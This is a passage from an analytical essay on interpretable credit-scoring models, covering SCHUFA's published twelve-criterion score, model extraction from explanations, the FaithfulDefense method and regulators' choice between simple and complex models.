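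Whether a small loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how many decisions are made and who is harmed by the errors. A lender with a million applications a year would make 17,000 more mistakes if it lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. Some would be loans that are not repaid, and others would be refusals of people who would have repaid, so applicants have an interest in accuracy too.

Babic and Cohen share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but they think the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is real. They argue that in medicine and elsewhere, developers sometimes can't build the most accurate algorithm in an interpretable form, so a law requiring interpretability would sometimes force people to use a less accurate one. They would prefer society to face this choice openly rather than avoid it by attaching explanations to black boxes.

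Their argument is strongest for images and text. A scorecard works because "one late payment" means the same thing in every application, but a single pixel has no fixed meaning. If a photograph of a mole shifts slightly to the left, nearly every pixel changes but the diagnosis doesn't, so no table of points per pixel could work. Words depend on their neighbours in a similar way, since "late" counts against an applicant in "always late" and for her in "never late".

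For images, Rudin proposes neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and classify the new picture by those resemblances. A doctor can check the matching parts to judge whether the comparison is sensible. But the network still calculates the resemblance in a way that nobody can read, so the matching parts explain less than a scorecard does. Lending is an easier case, because most of the information lenders use already comes in tables.

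### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

The credit bureau SCHUFA has tried a simple decision model on a large scale. It launched a new score on 17 March 2026, according to the trade association BIIA. The score ranges from 100 to 999 and is based on twelve criteria, each with its own points. SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time, and calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

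SCHUFA publishes the points. These are three of the criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment defaults | none: 264; settled two years ago: 152; settled one year ago: 135; just settled: 100 |
| Age of the oldest bank contract | 20 years or more: 69; ten years: 49; four years: 23; one year: 12; three months: 3; newer: 0; no contract: 18 |
| Credit enquiries by shops, phone companies and other non-banks in the past 12 months | none or one: 99; two: 71; three: 40; four or more: 0 |

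A 22-year-old who opened an account with an overdraft at 18, has never defaulted and has had three non-bank enquiries this year gets 264 + 23 + 40 = 327 of the 432 points available here. He can see that two fewer enquiries would have given him 59 more points, and that a fourth would take away 40. He can also find oddities, such as the fact that someone with no bank contract gets 18 points, loses them all by opening a first account with an overdraft, and has only 12 a year later.

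The old system was much harder to follow. heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, which covers a briefing by SCHUFA's managers before the launch, reports that there were more than 50 different scores. Consumers saw a base score, a weighted average that, according to SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, "does not actually play a role" in decisions. For years, then, people received a simplified stand-in for the scores that companies used, much like a surrogate.

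SCHUFA's managers acknowledged that simplifying the score would make it less accurate than it could have been. Andre Muhle, who heads the department for decision strategies, said that newer data alone would have improved the score's ability to separate good risks from bad ones. Removing inputs that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, used up that gain, so he expected the new score to be about as good as the old one. heise online reports no figures to support this forecast, which comes from the company that sells the score.

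The company also said it would keep using logistic regression and avoid complex AI models, because those would be harder to explain. This confirms that the old scores were hard to understand because of secrecy and the number of inputs, rather than difficult mathematics.

### What SCHUFA gave up and what it kept

According to a lecture report from Universität Hohenheim, Birkholz once defended keeping the algorithm secret by arguing that disclosure would help competitors. A competitor can now copy the published points, but it would still lack the records to apply them to, since SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people. For a credit bureau, the data are probably worth much more than the formula, which would explain why SCHUFA could publish the formula without losing much. A start-up whose only asset is its model has more to lose from disclosing it.

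In return, SCHUFA and its partner platform had gained more than 900,000 new registered users by 20 April, BIIA reports. SCHUFA was also preparing for a legal requirement, in force since 20 November, to disclose what most influences its score (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*).

SCHUFA did not disclose everything. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found other models alongside the new score, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA rejects the criticism that its new score lacks transparency. A mortgage applicant could therefore correctly add up the twelve numbers that make up her new score and still not know what the bank had seen.

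When SCHUFA last described its progress, about 25% of the firms that had bought its old industry scores were using the new score, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about half of all customers to switch by the end of 2026 and has set a transition period until the end of 2028. Until a lender switches, the published score reflects a different model from the one behind the lender's decisions.

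Other critics object to the criteria themselves. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the consumer federation vzbv, collects complaints made to Germany's consumer advice centres between March and May. One man with over €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts had a score of 695. Others lost points for changing banks or moving house, and a 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated ordinary features of being young as risks. vzbv chose especially striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

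Some of these complaints count in favour of the new score, because people could object to a criterion only once they knew about it. Others are about transparency, as several people still couldn't tell why their score had fallen, and some who asked SCHUFA got only general answers. Publishing the new points doesn't explain a drop from the old score, because the old formula remains secret.

In *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, Blasek (2025) welcomes the removal of age and address from the new score. But the 22-year-old's complaint shows how other inputs can stand in for age. A 22-year-old can't earn the full 69 points for a 20-year-old bank contract. Expatica also lists time at the current address as a criterion, and young people tend to move more often. Publishing the table makes such proxies easier to notice but doesn't remove them.

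Blasek also asks whether SCHUFA has replaced one black box with another, since the table gives the points without the statistics that justify them. In the version she examined, opening three accounts or credit cards within 28 days earned 82 points, while opening three within three months earned none. Readers can see this rule but cannot judge whether it makes sense. An interpretable model shows how it reaches a decision, but data on who repaid is needed to show that its rules predict anything.

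Another objection is that people could game a score if they knew how it worked. Rudin replies that if people can do this without becoming better risks, the score's designers probably chose poor inputs. SCHUFA's table has examples of both good and poor inputs. Paying bills to protect 264 points is what lenders want. But vzbv reports that some people feel they can no longer switch to a cheaper provider, which could leave them with less money to repay their debts.

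### Copying a model from its explanations

Most companies would not publish their whole model as SCHUFA did. They might still want to give truthful explanations of individual decisions, but a competitor could piece the model together from those.

Suppose a model calculates a score by multiplying each of 20 inputs by a fixed weight and adding a constant. A competitor who can submit test applications and see the scores could work out all 21 numbers from 21 well-chosen applications. If each explanation also stated how much the score would change per unit of every input, it would reveal all the weights, and the competitor could then calculate the constant from a single application's score.

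*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. The explanations it studies give the slope of the output with respect to each input. In a common type of network, these slopes stay constant until a hidden unit switches on or off, and the sudden change reveals that unit's weights. For a network with h hidden units, the number of queries needed to copy the network grows roughly as h × log h, regardless of the number of inputs. In experiments, copying a network from its slopes took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying it from its predictions.

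Few refusal letters reveal that much. A letter that names four reasons without numbers gives a competitor far less information than a list of exact slopes, and lenders can limit how many applications one person submits. Still, the result shows that a company with a valuable formula has a commercial reason to keep its explanations vague, even if it has no discrimination to hide.

### True explanations that give little away

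Zhong and colleagues worry that this fear drives companies towards black boxes with unreliable explanations, so they developed FaithfulDefense, a method for explaining a secret interpretable model truthfully while revealing as little of it as possible. It works on rule sets, which refuse an applicant if she matches at least one rule. Developers can convert a small stepped additive model into a rule set.

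The obvious explanation is the rule that she matched. If this is "income below £20,000", however, the letter reveals how the lender treats everyone in that income range. FaithfulDefense keeps the rule and adds other conditions that are true of her, chosen so that the longer statement covers as few people as possible:

minimise the number of people on record who match (rule + added conditions), using at most l added conditions

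Suppose 200 people on record earn less than £20,000, and the lender allows two added conditions. The applicant is under 26, rents her home and lives in Northside. Being under 26 excludes 150 of the 200, renting excludes 120 and living in Northside 90. The fast version of the method adds whichever condition excludes the most people, so it starts with age, which leaves 50. Of those 50, 45 rent and 20 live in Northside, so renting would exclude only five more people and Northside would exclude 30. The method therefore adds Northside, and the letter reads "we refuse people who earn less than £20,000, are under 26 and live in Northside." This is true of the lender's model, but it covers 20 people instead of 200.

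Choosing the best combination is a version of maximum coverage, a well-known hard problem. The step-by-step method is guaranteed to exclude at least 63% as many people as the best combination would. It usually took less than a tenth of a second, while an exact method usually took seconds. If an explanation that the lender has already given also fits a new applicant, the system reuses it, so she learns nothing that earlier applicants didn't.

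Zhong and colleagues tested this on the three credit data sets, with a simulated attacker who could submit 2,000 applications and use the answers to train a copy. On the FICO and German Credit data, the copies were usually less accurate than those made by an attacker who had received the plain rules or rules with randomly added conditions. Sometimes they were little better than copies made without explanations. The benefit was less clear on the small Kaggle data set.

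FaithfulDefense's explanations were also always true of the model, in that the model approved nobody who matched one. LIME's explanations, written as similar rules, wrongly matched 19.8% of the approved people in the FICO data, 15.7% in German Credit and 3.3% in the Kaggle data. In some tests, though, FaithfulDefense protected the model slightly less well than LIME after about 1,000 queries, because an attacker can build true explanations directly into a copy of the model. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no method can stop someone who can make enough queries.

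The more serious problem is that the applicant's letter names her age and district, which the lender in the example never considered. The letter still counts as faithful under the paper's definition, which requires an explanation to include every condition of a rule she matched but allows it to include others. If she moved to Southside, the explanation would no longer describe her, but she still would not get a loan. Zhong and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that the lender could split its income rule into several narrower rules without changing any decision, and the letter would then quote one of them exactly. Their logic is correct, but it shows that a true statement about a model's decisions need not reveal what the model relied on.

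The method would probably fail legally for the same reason. US lenders must name factors that they "actually considered or scored", and European applicants must be able to understand which of their data the provider used. Zhong and colleagues say that their approach hides whether the model uses a particular input. A lender using it might also wrongly tell people that their age contributed to their refusal, which would invite the complaints it wanted to avoid. FaithfulDefense is better suited to decisions for which the law doesn't require the provider to disclose the actual factors.

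### When a regulator should insist on simple models

A regulator could require lenders to use models it can read in full, or it could allow complex models and demand information about them. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) analyse this choice in *Unpacking the Black Box*. In their theory, the lender and the regulator want somewhat different things. For instance, the lender may care less about racial disparities. The regulator can understand only a limited amount about any model, so it has to decide what to ask.

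It could ask for a general explanation that summarises the model's average behaviour, as standard explanation tools do. Or it could ask for a targeted explanation, which concentrates on the point where the lender's interests and the public's diverge. The invented figures below show how the comparison works:

| Policy | Benefit from predictions | Harm from conflicting interests | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
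| Simple models only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Complex models, general explanation | 110 | 12 | 98 |
| Complex models, targeted explanation | 110 | 4 | **106** |

The general explanation does badly because it uses up the regulator's limited attention on behaviour that nobody disputes, while the targeted one makes the complex model worth having. But if the complex model's predictions were worth only 102, the net benefit with the targeted explanation would be 98, and the regulator would do better to insist on simple models.

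Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's main result is that restricting lenders to fully transparent models is wasteful if complex models are sufficiently better and the conflict of interest is limited, but makes sense if the conflict is severe or the gain in accuracy is small. When they applied this to consumer lending, they found that complex models with targeted oversight did better than simple ones for both the lender and the regulator.

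Rudin could accept the theory but dispute the size of the gain in accuracy, which she holds is usually close to zero for data like these. The FICO result, with its gap of 1.7 points, doesn't establish how large the gain is for lenders with richer data. A regulator could find out case by case by adopting Rudin's milder proposal and requiring each lender to report how well its best simple model performs.

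Targeted oversight also requires the regulator to know where the conflict is and to get honest answers about it. For racial disparities, the regulator can calculate the approval gap itself. A conflict nobody has thought of is harder to target, but someone reading a complete scorecard might notice it by accident.

A refused applicant also learns nothing about her own case from a targeted explanation given to the regulator. The regulator might confirm that a lender treats two groups equally, while applicant 10 still doesn't know that she was refused because of her postcode. Both would get their answers from a scorecard, which is a reason to prefer one in lending even if it is slightly less accurate.
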